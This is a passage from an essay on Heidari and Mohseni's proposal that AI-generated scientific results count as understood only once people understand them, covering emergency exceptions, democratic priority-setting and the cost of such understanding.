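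Heidari and Mohseni reply that their test governs what counts as understood in science, not which treatments doctors may use. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works, and they still use lithium that way. A drug that AI finds and that passes clinical trials can go to patients at once, labelled as verified but not yet understood. Heidari and Mohseni would also have papers say when an argument relies on a result nobody understands. OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture is already such a case. According to 72news.ru, the proof has simplified the work of the number theorist Dongryul Kim, but he told the Financial Times that he does not know whether anyone understands it yet.

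For emergencies, they go further and would let AI investigate and interpret without anyone keeping up with its work. They set four conditions: the stakes are exceptional, the people affected or their representatives agree through a democratic process, researchers disclose what they have done, and the results get priority for later study. People would still have to decide which questions to pursue and what the findings mean for them.

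So the emergency track removes the delay that comes from understanding, but the democratic process of deciding could still take months, which is too long in an epidemic. A legislature could avoid this delay by agreeing in advance on what counts as an emergency, such as a new infection above a certain death rate, and who may declare one.

Outside emergencies, deliberation need not delay research if agents work on this year's priorities while people discuss next year's. A Parkinson's partnership that takes a year to set priorities does not stop anyone from testing Parkinson's drugs in the meantime. Clinical trials also take years, which gives people time to discuss what a treatment is for before it reaches patients. But a year of deliberation leads to deaths when the current priorities are badly wrong and agents keep working on them. A patient whose disease nobody put on the list would lose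 that year, and would have good reason to want a faster panel or an AI that could flag what the panel had missed.

Heidari and Mohseni concede that their replies do not remove the cost entirely, because money spent on understanding treatments that already work cannot be spent on finding new ones. They think understanding is worth the money, partly because a society that cannot explain its medicines cannot tell what has gone wrong when one fails. People would also have to find time to decide how much of the budget understanding deserves.
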